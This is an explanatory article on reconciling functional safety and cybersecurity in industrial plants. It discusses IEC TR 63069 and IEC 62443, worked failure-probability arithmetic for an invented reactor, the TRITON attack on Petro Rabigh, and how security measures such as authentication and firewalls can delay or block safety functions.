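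In the two-building example, an engineer who assumes authentication while calculating a failure probability has made a conditional claim that somebody can check. But if the engineer leaves authentication out because the environment is supposedly secure, the omission makes the assumption false. The example therefore refutes any use of the assumption as a reason to omit protection, but not its use in a conditional evaluation of a finished design. The two uses are easy to confuse when one team does both jobs.

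Security specialists can make the same mistake about safety work. One who sees that every message has an error check might suppose the safety engineers have already dealt with altered messages. BSI's guide warns about such mutual assumptions. Teams that work in isolation can't verify each other's assumptions, so they tend to assume the best. The guide recommends identifying and recording assumptions at every stage and having each team test the other's.

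### Threats that nobody listed

A security team can only protect against the threats in its threat-risk assessment, even if it talks to the safety engineers. Ladkin found no suggestion that anyone has to evaluate that assessment for completeness. He calls it "inappropriately rash" to assume that the environment is sufficient without explicitly trying to check it.

He prefers a definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. In its method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks, a security environment is a written description of the conditions in which people will use a piece of equipment. It has four parts, which might contain the following for the two-building plant:

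| What the ETSI description has to include | Possible entry for the two-building plant |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about the intended use, the users, the physical surroundings and the connections | The cables run only between the two buildings, and only maintenance staff have keys to the repeater cabinets |
| The other assets involved, and how they interact with the equipment under analysis | Sensors and actuators in building B exchange messages with the computer in building A |
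| The threats that require protection, and who might carry them out | A member of the maintenance staff alters messages at a repeater |
| The organisation's security policies | Two people must be present whenever anybody opens a repeater cabinet |

The communication engineers would have learned from the third row that they needed more than a CRC. If that row were missing, an assessor could notice that the list contained no insiders. A collection of countermeasures alone gives the assessor much less to examine, because it doesn't record which threats each measure is for.

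A list of threats also makes a limited kind of proof possible. Ladkin mentions BAN logic, a formal method for reasoning about what the parties to an authentication protocol are entitled to believe. In theory, an analyst could use it to show that the countermeasures suffice against every threat on the list, though Ladkin admits that such reasoning isn't easy. The proof would be complete only relative to the list, and he points out that it would not entitle the safety engineer to assume security in general, because the list might omit some threats.

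Nobody can close that gap entirely. StJohn-Green and Wetherill explain that an attack tree, the security counterpart of a fault tree, can't be shown to be complete. It is limited by its analysts' imagination and detailed knowledge of the system, and attackers may later invent techniques that the analysts could not have foreseen. BSI's guide also warns that following a recognised method doesn't guarantee that analysts will find every threat or hazard. Ladkin's complaint about IEC TR 63069 is that somebody should write down the threats, somebody else should check the list for gaps, and the safety claim should extend no further than the list. This is easier to meet than a demand for a complete list, which would count against every kind of security analysis, including his own.

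### Conflicts and secrecy

Matthew Squair asked how security engineers can know which countermeasures might harm the system's safety if safety engineers can ignore security. Better lists don't solve this problem. Ladkin thought the authors had ignored the point and would have to confront it. When he asked where engineers resolve contradictory requirements, he was replying to the claim that the safety and security analyses can be completely separated.

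This objection applies less to the published report than it would to a complete separation of safety and security work. The report's compatibility principle and its subclause on trade-offs give the teams a place to resolve contradictions, but the report doesn't provide a method for resolving them or require the teams to do so.

Actual practice may be worse than the guidance. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the consultancy Adelard, wrote that safety and security assessments are separate in most cases he sees, and that the safety assessor sometimes isn't allowed to see the security recommendations, on "need to know" grounds. Bishop confirmed that the recommendations sometimes conflict, and wanted at least some coordination or review to decide which takes priority. Hunter agreed, and wrote that bringing specialists together used to be the job of systems engineering and that an organisation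 without this discipline runs a risk for that reason alone.

Bishop's account also bears on the assumption that security is effective. An assessor who can't see the security recommendations can't tell what they protect against, so the person who signs the safety assessment has to take the assumption on faith. There are good reasons to restrict details of vulnerabilities, since an attacker could use them, but the assessor doesn't need the details of an unrepaired flaw. It would help the assessor a good deal to know which threats the security team considered, which countermeasures the safety claim relies on, and when somebody last checked them.

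### How far Hunter and Ladkin disagree

Hunter concedes much of this in defending the sentence. He admits that the wording could be better and that safety engineers need assurance first. He prefers an approach in which security experts "establish, maintain, and assure" several layers of protection based on a current threat assessment, and he adds that newly discovered vulnerabilities and methods of attack limit how far anyone can trust the countermeasures to remain effective. He is therefore defending a conditional assumption that someone must keep checking, and Ladkin's strongest objections don't apply to it.

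Ladkin replied that some of Hunter's colleagues in the working group mean the sentence literally. He said they believe safety evaluation and security evaluation have nothing to do with each other and should stay that way. Hunter declined to answer for them. Ladkin's account is second-hand and comes from an opponent, but it shows why the wording matters. Readers of a standards document see the sentence without Hunter's explanation.

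Hunter and Ladkin also disagree about whether safety and security work need to be separate. Hunter considers integrated risk management impractical. Ladkin thinks it is perfectly possible to treat accidental and intentional malfunctions of electronic systems the same way, by asking how a malfunction could happen and what would reduce it. He regards fault trees without numbers and attack trees as essentially the same technique, and thinks any real conflict lies in the two fields' different notions of risk.

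StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn against treating an attack tree as equivalent to a fault tree, but their reason is that nobody can show the attack tree to be complete. Both positions can be right. Engineers may be able to draw one diagram that includes a stuck valve and a rewritten program, yet have a failure rate only for the valve. Hunter's claim that integration is impractical is therefore more convincing for calculating failure rates than for finding causes. Safety engineers can still consider how an intruder might defeat the trip, even without a failure rate for the attack.

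### Protection that ages

If the reactor's security team has listed the threats, explained its countermeasures to the safety engineers and demonstrated that they work, it is reasonable on that day to assume that security is effective. BSI's guide is largely about what can go wrong with such assumptions, before and after that day. Each of its short cards describes a common assumption, explains why it is dangerous and suggests what to do instead. The panel lists IEC TR 63069 among its useful references and doesn't single it out for criticism, but several of the cards apply to it.

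One card concerns the assumption of a perfect security boundary, with everything the system depends on inside and all its adversaries outside. According to the panel, no software-based system has such a boundary, because its developers and operators always depend on other systems that they don't control. In the reactor plant, the safety controller may be in a locked cabinet behind a firewall, but its program comes from a workstation that runs the vendor's software and another company's operating system. The controller therefore depends on suppliers outside the boundary. The panel wants companies to identify such dependencies and plan for them instead of concentrating on the risks they can observe and control directly.

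Another card describes a conflict over change. Safety approval requires a system that stays the same, but security requires frequent updates because people keep discovering vulnerabilities and inventing attacks. The apparent solution is to leave the safety system static and protect it with "an adaptive security shield". In the reactor plant, the controller would keep its approved program for twenty years while the security team updated the firewall around it. A company that took the layered separation literally might build something close to this.

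The panel concludes that this model "cannot be effectively realized". It says only that the emergent properties of systems and the continuing needs of security restrict the design of the safety system. In the reactor example, this could affect the safety controller in two ways. If researchers find a flaw in the controller's software, a new firewall rule may block the known attack, but only a change to the controller removes the flaw, and the safety team then has to evaluate the controller again. If a new countermeasure requires the controller to authenticate its messages, a controller that can't do so has to be replaced, however good its PFD. Hunter points to the same pressure when he warns that delaying security updates to keep a system stable can leave published vulnerabilities open.

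The panel's verdict is a judgement by practitioners, not the result of a study. The guide carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect BSI's official position, and since StJohn-Green and Oliveira both sat on the panel, their agreement with the verdict is not independent support. The panel also doesn't say how long a static system might remain adequately protected behind a well-maintained shield. For a controller with few connections, it could be years. The verdict does refute the idea that a company can establish a security environment once and rely on it for the life of the plant, but it leaves room for assuming effective security until a stated expiry date.

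Setting the date is difficult. Oliveira treats a lack of scheduled reviews as a symptom of misplaced confidence, but StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that scheduled reviews are not enough, because the discovery of a single vulnerability can suddenly change the risk. They want the organisation to be able to recognise when its assessment is no longer valid. BSI's guide adds that attackers may stay hidden for some time before they do any damage, and that the effects of an attack can look like ordinary faults. The company may therefore keep relying on the assumption after it has become false, with no incident to prompt a review. As well as responding to news, it needs regular checks, such as comparing the program in the controller with the approved copy every month.

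### Writing the condition down

Two proposals in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* (Ladkin, 2019) would make the assumption of effective security usable. The first is that engineers consider vulnerabilities during the hazard analysis and devise requirements to deal with them, as they do for other hazards. The second is that they document which vulnerabilities they considered and how far the system is protected against each, and give this record to the plant's operators. The operators need it because they will still be running the plant when the protection changes.

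For the reactor, the safety record might then read as follows:

> The high-pressure trip has a PFD of 5×10⁻³ provided that only the engineering workstation can change the safety controller's program, the program matches the approved copy, and the sensor cable remains in its locked duct. The security team has tested these protections against the listed threats, which include a dismissed contractor with network access and a technician with an infected laptop. If the monthly comparison of the program with the approved copy fails or is overdue, anybody finds an unexplained login on the workstation, or the vendor announces a flaw in the controller, the claim lapses until both teams have reviewed it.

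The calculation is unchanged, and the safety team still hasn't had to estimate the probability of an attack. But an assessor can now ask for evidence of each condition, and an operator who finds an unexplained login knows that the PFD is no longer supported. The record prevents the company from presenting a conditional figure as an unconditional one. It doesn't protect the reactor against unlisted threats or make listed attacks less likely to succeed.

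None of this conflicts with Hunter's account of what the working group intended, and adding it to IEC TR 63069 would take only a few more sentences. Agreement on IEC 61508 was harder to reach. Ladkin reported in September 2019 that the teams revising IEC 61508 were "strenuously" disputing both of his proposals, and a rival proposal would have excluded security analysis from the standard.

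## What happens to a safety claim when the assumed protection fails?

The reactor's safety record gives a PFD of 5×10⁻³, assuming the security countermeasures work. If they fail, the damage to the safety claim depends on what the attacker does. An intruder who disables the high-pressure trip and then causes the overpressure is much more dangerous than one who disables it and waits. The reactor's figures are all invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any plant whose safety functions run on programmable equipment.

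### A trip that is off for 1% of the time

With 0.1 demands a year, and leaving any relief valve aside, the company can expect:

0.1 × 5×10⁻³ = 5×10⁻⁴ ruptures a year

That is one rupture in 2,000 years. Now suppose an intruder disables the trip unnoticed, so that it is out of action for 1% of the time. The intruder does nothing else, and the cooling falters as often as before. The trip still misses one demand in 200 while it is on, but misses every demand while it is off:

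PFD = 0.99 × 5×10⁻³ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.5×10⁻²

This is outside the SIL 2 band, and ruptures become three times as frequent. The margin is small, because the trip drops out of SIL 2 if intruders disable it for more than about 44 hours a year.

The 1% depends on how often intruders get in and how long they go unnoticed. A single 73-day breach in twenty years is enough to reach it. During those 73 days the plant has no trip, and a rupture is 200 times as likely as usual. If the company found the breach within a week, the average PFD over the twenty years would be about 6×10⁻³, which is still SIL 2, so quick detection can keep the claim valid for this kind of attack.

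A trip that is off for 1% of the time still reduces the risk by a factor of 67. Denrich Sananda, a security consultant, writes in *Silent failure* (Processing Magazine, 2026) that a SIL figure becomes meaningless if its assumptions are invalid. That is too strong for this case, but closer to the truth when the attacker also controls the demand.

### An attacker who also causes the overpressure

An intruder who has reached both the safety controller and the ordinary control system can disable the trip, then stop the cooling and open the feed. Let q be the chance of this happening in a given year. Each such attack ends in a rupture, so the total rupture frequency is about 5×10⁻⁴ + q a year. If q is 0.01, that is about 21 times the frequency the company calculated.

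| Situation | Ruptures a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Protection works | 5×10⁻⁴ | 2,000 years |
| Trip disabled for 1% of the time | 1.5×10⁻³ | 670 years |
| Combined attack, q = 0.01 | 1.05×10⁻² | 95 years |
| Combined attack, with a trip ten times as reliable | 1.005×10⁻² | 100 years |
| Combined attack, with the original trip and a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands | 1.05×10⁻⁴ | 9,500 years |

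Raising the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 3 makes almost no difference, because the attacker disables the better trip too. The relief valve helps a great deal if the attacker can't reach it and it is large enough to handle any overpressure the attacker can cause.

The company multiplied 0.1 by 5×10⁻³, which is valid only if the trip is no more likely to be out of order when the pressure rises than at other times. This is a reasonable assumption for accidental failures, because a failing pump doesn't make a valve stick. But an attacker can disable the trip and then raise the pressure, in which case the chance that the trip fails is 1, whatever its PFD.

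At many plants, engineers multiply more than two numbers. In *layers of protection analysis*, they multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the chance that each successive safeguard fails. If the reactor's operators miss one alarm in ten, the calculated rate falls to 5×10⁻⁵. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that adversaries may undermine the independence of these layers. For example, an intruder who can falsify the operators' screens removes the alarm and the trip together, so the alarm no longer provides the extra tenfold reduction.

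They also warn that a hazard the analysts had dismissed as not credible can become realistic under attack. For example, the reactor's trip is designed for a pressure rise that takes two seconds. An attacker who opens the feed and stops the cooling together might make the pressure rise in one second, and then even a working trip would act too late.

For the company to ignore q safely, q would have to be small compared with 5×10⁻⁴. A tenth of that, 5×10⁻⁵, means one successful attack in 20,000 years. A record without successful attacks can't establish a rate that low. If no attack succeeds in T years of operation, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/T, so the company would need 60,000 reactor-years without a successful attack, for example 3,000 similar plants over twenty years. Even that record would cover only past attackers, with the motives and tools they had then. Penetration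 tests can't establish the rate either, because a failed attempt shows only that those testers couldn't break in using those methods.

An obscure plant with few connections may well have a q far below 5×10⁻⁵, but nobody can demonstrate that.

### The attack on Petro Rabigh

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controllers were Triconex models made by Schneider Electric. Investigators call the intruders' malware TRITON or TRISIS.

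Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study built from public reports, says the intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. On 2 June their malware accidentally shut down one safety controller and halted the refinery. Engineers attributed this to a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week. On 4 August six controllers shut it down again, this time for ten days, costing about $938,000 in lost revenue. Nobody was hurt in either shutdown.

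Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the response to the August shutdown, described the plant's defences at a conference in Miami in January 2019. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports his account. The security company Dragos had already published an analysis of the malware, Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017). Between them, these accounts show that the plant had most of the protections a security team would ask for:

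| What the plant relied on | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| A buffer zone with a firewall between the office and control networks | The firewall was poorly configured, and intruders crossed the zone (Dark Reading) |
| Logins that only authorised staff could use | Intruders used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation (Idaho National Laboratory) |
| A physical key switch on the safety controller that blocks program changes | The switch was in the "program" position while the plant was running (Dragos) |
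| Antivirus software | It flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool, but the intrusion continued (Dark Reading) |

Gutmanis said that the plant had a secure architecture "on paper". A safety engineer who asked whether it had a firewall, a login and a key switch would have been told yes each time. Apparently nobody knew that these countermeasures, though in place, were not effective. In the terms of IEC TR 63069, the plant therefore had no security environment.

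Phil Neray of the security company CyberX told Dark Reading that there were "no clear definitions of which team was responsible" for checking that the controls worked. He was an outside commentator whose company sold industrial security products, but the key switch supports his point. It is a security measure on safety equipment, so the safety and security teams could each easily leave it to the other.

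### The shutdown in June

The June shutdown was the best chance to discover that the protection had failed. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), the investigation covered the mechanics and the engineering but not cybersecurity. The intruders then had another 63 days, close to the 73-day breach after which the invented reactor would no longer meet SIL 2.

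Who was responsible is in dispute. Gutmanis blamed Schneider Electric for diagnosing a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that the plant's own staff had removed the processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California, and that the memory was lost when the power went off. However, a detailed reconstruction published by E&E News in March 2019 reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests on site.

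Schneider's own account is more instructive about layered separation. The company said it could only check whether the controllers were working correctly within their safety function, and it found no fault. Within that limit, the check was probably correct. But an engineer who assumes that security is effective will look for a worn part when a controller trips for no visible reason, and will be reassured to find the controller healthy.

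### Why the plant shut down safely

A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This protects against random faults, such as a flipped bit in one memory chip, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in two processors at once.

In August the program code in the redundant processors failed a validation check, and the controllers brought the plant to a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes this to bugs in the malware. The safety engineering therefore worked, and Dragos fairly argues that a security breach of a safety system isn't dangerous as long as the system fails safe.

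It was also luck, because three processors that correctly run the same malicious program will vote unanimously. US prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted the safety system to behave unsafely while appearing to operate normally. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced the indictment in March 2022, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the integrity check stopped the attack only because the attackers made a programming mistake, which no engineer could have relied on in a safety analysis.

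According to the FBI, the malware altered the *firmware*, the built-in software that runs the controller, in the controller's working memory. This matters for the reactor's safety record, which relies on a monthly comparison between the controller's program and the approved copy. A comparison that covered only the plant's own program might have missed the change.

### What the attackers could have done

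At Petro Rabigh the intruders had reached both systems they would have needed for a combined attack, the ordinary control system and the safety controllers. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) reports on the investigation by FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh hired. The intruders did not use their foothold in the control system to manipulate the process or even to study it. They concentrated on keeping their access to the safety controllers.

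According to a US government analysis that SecurityWeek quotes, attackers could cause physical harm if they degraded the process and its safety system at the same time. Gutmanis said the worst case would be a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

Several important facts remain uncertain:

- **The purpose.** FireEye thought the activity looked like a state preparing for a later attack. Others have suggested that the plant was a testing ground. E&E News reported in 2019 that the ultimate goal was unknown.
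- **The intended effect on the process.** Dragos did not have the separate files used with the malware, which carried the replacement program, and said it did not know what the exact safety implications would be.
- **The date of entry.** Miller and colleagues put the intruders in the network for almost a year before they reached the safety workstation. Dragos's chief executive told Dark Reading they had been there since 2014. Some of their tools date from 2014, which may explain the earlier date, but Miller and colleagues say that a 2014 date in the tools' settings is unrelated to the timeline of the intrusion.

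The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. FireEye found the group behind the malware inside a second critical facility, and the indictment alleges that the group tried and failed to break into a US company in 2018.

### How common are attacks on safety functions?

Publicly known cases are rare. In a June 2025 white paper, Dragos lists five families of malware made for industrial control systems before 2020, and only one, TRISIS, was built to attack a safety controller.

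A more recent case did not involve special malware. In April 2026 the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other US bodies warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that attackers linked to Iran were disrupting industrial controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet. The agencies extended the warning in July. According to IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026), a summary by a security consultancy, the attackers had changed the controller program at one US victim to disable safety shutdown and alarm functions, so unsafe conditions could develop without warning.

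Trend Micro's *Federal Agencies Warn of Ongoing PLC Exploitation Against Critical U.S. Infrastructure* (2026) adds that attackers in this campaign altered operators' displays to hide what was happening, and connected with the manufacturers' own engineering software, as a technician would. These warnings concern programmable controllers in general, so the disabled functions may have run in an ordinary controller rather than a separate safety instrumented system, but the difference is small for the people nearby. The case resembles the reactor example in which one intruder removes both the alarm and the trip.

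Official warnings about safety products are easier to find than attacks on them. A May bulletin from CISA (2026), for instance, lists an updated advisory covering Schneider's M580 Safety controllers. Such an advisory reports a weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

The public record almost certainly omits some attacks. Petro Rabigh's first shutdown would have been recorded as a mechanical fault if the second had not happened, and StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that neither attackers nor victims have much reason to publicise an intrusion. A survey of industrial companies by the training organisation SANS also found that incidents were up 1.7 times and detection was slowing, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. The survey isn't specific to safety controllers, but slower detection would lengthen the time a trip could be off unnoticed.

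### Protection that has to last for decades

Dragos argued in 2017 that attacks like TRISIS would be hard to repeat. Every safety system is configured for its own process, so an attacker who wants to cause physical damage has to learn how that process works, write software for its controller and stay hidden throughout. This was a good reason to expect few such attacks, but it is weakening. *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, Help Net Security's article on Dragos's 2026 annual review, describes state-aligned groups that collect configuration and alarm files to learn how processes behave.

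AI reduces the other part of the work, finding flaws and writing software that exploits them. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with "stronger bug hunting", according to a Help Net Security headline. Restricting access to the best models delays attackers only for a limited time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about half a year. Defenders can use the same tools, and a manufacturer that finds a flaw first can repair it.

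But a repair helps a plant only after somebody installs it. Schneider fixed the flaw in the Triconex controller in June 2018, and in March 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable. Suppose the reactor company needs three months to test and install each repair. If researchers find one serious flaw in its controller every ten years, the controller runs with a known, unrepaired flaw 2.5% of the time. If AI raises the rate to one flaw a year, the share becomes 25%. These figures are also invented, and a known flaw does not by itself disable the trip.

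Authentication can also weaken over time. Dragos notes that newer Triconex controllers use X.509 mutual authentication, in which the controller and the workstation check each other's digital certificates. A certificate proves identity only while nobody can forge its digital signature. Most signatures in use today depend on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Anyone who could forge a signature could pose as the approved workstation and send the controller a new program. A controller installed in 2018 may still be running in 2040, so its certificates have to resist the attacks that are possible by then.

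The intended replacements rely largely on lattice problems, which cryptographers chose because they are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic published a faster quantum method, found by one of its AI models, for solving certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method doesn't break the current US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue moving to the new cryptography. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that separate, unpublished discoveries concern cryptography now in use. US officials responded to these discoveries by urging a faster switch, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

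Plant owners can't yet tell whether the unpublished discoveries affect their controllers. They can find out which cryptographic methods each device uses and whether the manufacturer can change them without replacing the device. If not, the certificates may stop protecting the controller long before it wears out. Even when the methods can be changed, each change requires another safety evaluation.

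## How can security measures harm a safety function, and how is that prevented?

A security measure can stop a safety function just as an intruder can, so the safety team has to repeat its evaluation after a change to the cryptography. The third principle of IEC TR 63069, compatibility of implementations, addresses this danger. The harm is usually accidental and can happen even when every component works as designed.

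### Half a second too long

The reactor's high-pressure trip has two seconds to act. Suppose its steps take the following times, which are invented like the plant's other figures:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The sensor registers the pressure | 0.3 s |
| The message reaches the safety controller | 0.1 s |
| The controller decides to trip | 0.2 s |
| The valves move | 1.0 s |
| Total | 1.6 s |

That leaves 0.4 s to spare. The security team now has the sensor authenticate its messages so that an intruder can't falsify the reading. This normally adds a few milliseconds, but when a message fails the check, the controller makes the sensor authenticate again, which takes 0.5 s. The trip then takes 2.1 s, and the vessel ruptures.

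A test under light network load would still show about 1.6 s. If retries delay 1% of demands at random, the PFD triples, as it would if somebody switched the trip off 1% of the time. The effect could be worse if retries are not random. When the cooling starts to fail, dozens of alarms may load the network at once and damage or delay the sensor's messages, so a retry is most likely when the pressure is rising. The safety team therefore needs to know the longest delay under heavy load rather than the average.

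### Blocked messages

A security device can also block a legitimate message. Hunter's example is a patch to security software that causes false detections and so blocks a railway interlocking. Suppose a device in the reactor plant inspects the sensor's messages and wrongly blocks one in a million. At ten messages a second, the sensor sends about 315 million a year, so the device would wrongly block about 315 of them.

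The effect depends on how the controller treats a missing message. If it trips the reactor every time, the plant shuts down almost daily. If it trips only after three missing messages in a row, random errors will practically never shut the plant down, and a broken link delays the response by about 0.3 s, which is still within the time allowed. A controller that kept using the last normal reading would be dangerous. A device that has learned what normal traffic looks like might pass harmless messages for years, then block a high reading because such readings are rare, and the controller would continue as if the reading were normal.

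Squair asked on the system safety mailing list whether a whitelist would need the same assurance as the safety function whose messages it filters. Ladkin agreed that it would, which for a SIL 3 function would mean producing nearly 60 documents. A device that only listens to a copy of the traffic and raises an alarm takes less work. It can't block genuine messages, but it also doesn't stop false ones.

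Encryption can weaken a safety check without blocking or delaying anything. According to *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022), a paper on a wireless link for industrial sensors, engineers may no longer be able to guarantee the risk reduction needed for a SIL once they encrypt a safety message. The paper mentions a short encrypted message that arrived with completely different content. This can happen when a single bit damaged in transit scrambles a whole block of the message during decryption. A well-chosen CRC always catches a few wrong bits, but it can miss a thoroughly scrambled message. A 16-bit CRC, for example, misses about one in 65,536. The receiver can avoid the problem by checking an authentication code and discarding damaged messages before decrypting them.

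### Expired certificates, locked screens and maintenance

Certificates expire on a fixed date, even if the equipment still works. If the company installs two redundant sensors and issues both certificates on the same day, both sensors drop out together despite the redundancy. EU Rail's *Support for Essential Functions* (2026), a review of security requirements for European railway equipment, lists several precautions. Devices have to request new certificates a set number of days before the old ones expire. Where a safety connection has two channels, the device reconnects only one at a time, and each network interface has its own certificate.

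Security measures can also lock out operators. An operator who mistypes a password several times while alarms are sounding may trigger a lockout meant for someone guessing passwords. An automatic screen lock could shut out an operator who has spent ten minutes at another panel. The reactor's trip would still act automatically, but the operator might be unable to reduce the feed early enough to prevent the trip.

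Maintenance can also cause failures. Hunter warns against untested security changes to a network switch. In the reactor plant, such a change might put the sensor's messages behind routine data in the queue, and nobody would notice until the network was busy. He also warns that penetration testing on a live system could block a safety function or trigger it by accident. Testers send equipment messages that its designers didn't expect, and some equipment can't handle them. Ladkin points to a US government advisory about industrial equipment that certain input values could permanently disable. Such tests are much safer on an identical spare system or while the reactor is shut down.

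### Failing closed and failing safe

Security engineers often want a device to *fail closed*, refusing access when it can't tell whether the access is legitimate. Safety engineers want equipment to fail to a safe state. These goals can conflict. An electronic door lock that stays locked in a power cut keeps burglars out but may trap people in a fire.

Under the railway requirements, a device must refuse to connect if the other side's certificate has been withdrawn, or if the device has no valid information about withdrawn certificates. A failure of the server that publishes this information can therefore cut off a device whose own certificate is valid. A device that controls physical equipment must also be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state, usually the safe one, when it can't continue normal operation. If the designers connect these two requirements properly, a failed security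 check leads to a safe stop.

This works for the reactor's trip as well. If the controller receives no authenticated reading for 0.3 s, it shuts the feed and opens the vent. The plant then loses production, and an intruder who can jam the link can now shut down the plant at will. Frequent shutdowns also affect safety indirectly. BSI's guide says excessive tripping and alarms could lead people to make ad hoc modifications. At the reactor, a technician might bypass the trip to keep the plant running.

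The solution fails where safety depends on something running. Suppose the reactor also had an emergency cooling pump that started on a command over the network. A firewall that failed closed would block the command, and switching off an output would not make the reactor safe. The company would have to give that command its own cable, or make the pump start automatically when it loses contact with the controller. An unwanted start would waste some water, which is a much smaller problem than an overheated reactor.

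### When safety measures let intruders in

Principle 2 of IEC TR 63069 covers the opposite danger, that safety arrangements let someone bypass security. These arrangements often start as sensible precautions. For example, the reactor company might keep an emergency account on the engineering workstation and give the whole shift the password, so that nobody is locked out at night. Years later, a dismissed contractor might still know the password, and nobody could tell from the log who had used the account.

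The account also lets anyone who logs in with it rewrite the safety controller's program, which no emergency at the reactor requires. A button wired directly to the trip would be better, because it needs no password and the worst an intruder can do with it is stop production. Emergency access is much less risky if it only lets people move the plant towards its safe state. Where operators need wider powers, an override that expires automatically limits the damage.

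Convenience creates similar openings. BSI's panel describes a technician who plugs in a Bluetooth or Wi-Fi dongle to update a device, is called away and leaves the dongle in place. It also lists unlocked panels, shared logins and shared access cards as warning signs. The key switch left in the "program" position at Petro Rabigh was one such opening.

Postponed patches are harder to avoid. An update may make the device unavailable while it installs, so EU Rail relies on a procedure that allows updates to safety systems only in a special configuration mode. If the reactor company can enter this mode only during its yearly shutdown, a patch released at a random time waits six months on average. In the meantime, the company can reduce the danger by closing the route to the flaw, for example by disconnecting the workstation, since the reactor can run without it. A manufacturer can help by keeping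 the communication software separate from the safety program, so that a patch to one leaves the other unchanged. The safety team would still need to test the timing, but would have less to re-evaluate.

### The essential functions in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 has a general rule to protect essential functions, which include ordinary control as well as safety functions. Huehn, in *Terminology in IEC 62443*, sums it up as meaning that security may not impede these functions. An emergency stop, for instance, must work without a panicked person having to type a password. "Support of essential functions" comes first among the constraints common to all the security requirements in both IEC 62443-3-3, which covers whole control systems (IEC, *Industrial communication networks*, 2013), and IEC 62443-4-2, which covers individual components.

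CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the European edition, may change the rule for components. It would require any component that its supplier expects to become part of a larger system to follow the constraints that protect the system's essential functions, and it refers to IEC 62443-3-3 for examples. The draft's guidance also calls it "essential" that authentication doesn't prevent local emergency actions, but this isn't in the requirement itself.

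Several security requirements have exceptions that make the rule workable:

- **Logins.** Under the draft amendment, an authorised user can disable authentication in a place with physical access control, to support critical operations. A locked control room could qualify.
- **Lockouts and screen locks.** The guidance in IEC 62443-3-3 makes exceptions for workstations where operators have to respond immediately in an emergency.
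- **Permissions.** At SL 3 and above, IEC 62443-3-3 requires a supervisor override, which temporarily sets aside the limits on what a user may do. EU Rail requires one on any operator interface that is needed to control an essential service.

Each exception gives up some security in the control room, so the lock on the control room door has to make up for it.

It is less clear which products have essential functions. Huehn, who mostly develops safety-related products, is sure that those do but unsure about ordinary automation equipment, and says people often confuse essential functions with a product's main function. Kumar (2025), in *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 CIP Essential function and verification details*, correctly notes that an assessment has to identify the essential functions and that testers check whether they remain available during tests such as denial-of-service tests. But Kumar defines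 them as business functions such as payroll. A tester who followed that definition could pass a controller without checking its trip function.

The manufacturer can't ensure alone that security measures won't harm a safety function. Rockwell Automation's *Develop Secure High Availability Systems*, a manual for industrial controllers, lists reading inputs, running the user's program, sending outputs and the safety function itself as essential. It leaves customers to identify the specific functions in their own application and to share responsibility for ensuring that security settings don't harm those functions. This is fair, since Rockwell can't know that a particular reactor bursts after two seconds. But it means that a certified controller can still be too slow once a customer has configured it.

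### Checking a measure before using it

An *impact review* examines how each security measure affects the essential functions. EU Rail's document, for example, marks 10 requirements as supporting essential functions and 15 as harming availability, and gives a mitigation for each of the 15. EU Rail therefore interprets the rule as allowing adverse effects that have been recorded and mitigated.

Some of the mitigations look weak. For example, a device may refuse to communicate if staff enter a wrong network address, and the listed remedy is to train staff in their security responsibilities. Training is all or part of the remedy in six of the 15 cases. The review also describes effects only in terms of availability, and doesn't include delays or the consequences for a train. It is a good way to find where a security measure might interfere with a safety function, but it doesn't show that the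 function still works.

*Regression tests* can show that by repeating earlier tests after a change. The reactor company could simulate a high pressure at the sensor and time the valves, first under normal conditions, then with the network overloaded, a certificate expired or the link cut. It has to run the overload test while the network is flooded. EU Rail requires a device to work normally *after* such a flood, and recommends testing this with at least one minute of saturation and 30 seconds to check for normal operation. A device could pass that test and still miss the reactor's two-second limit during the flood.

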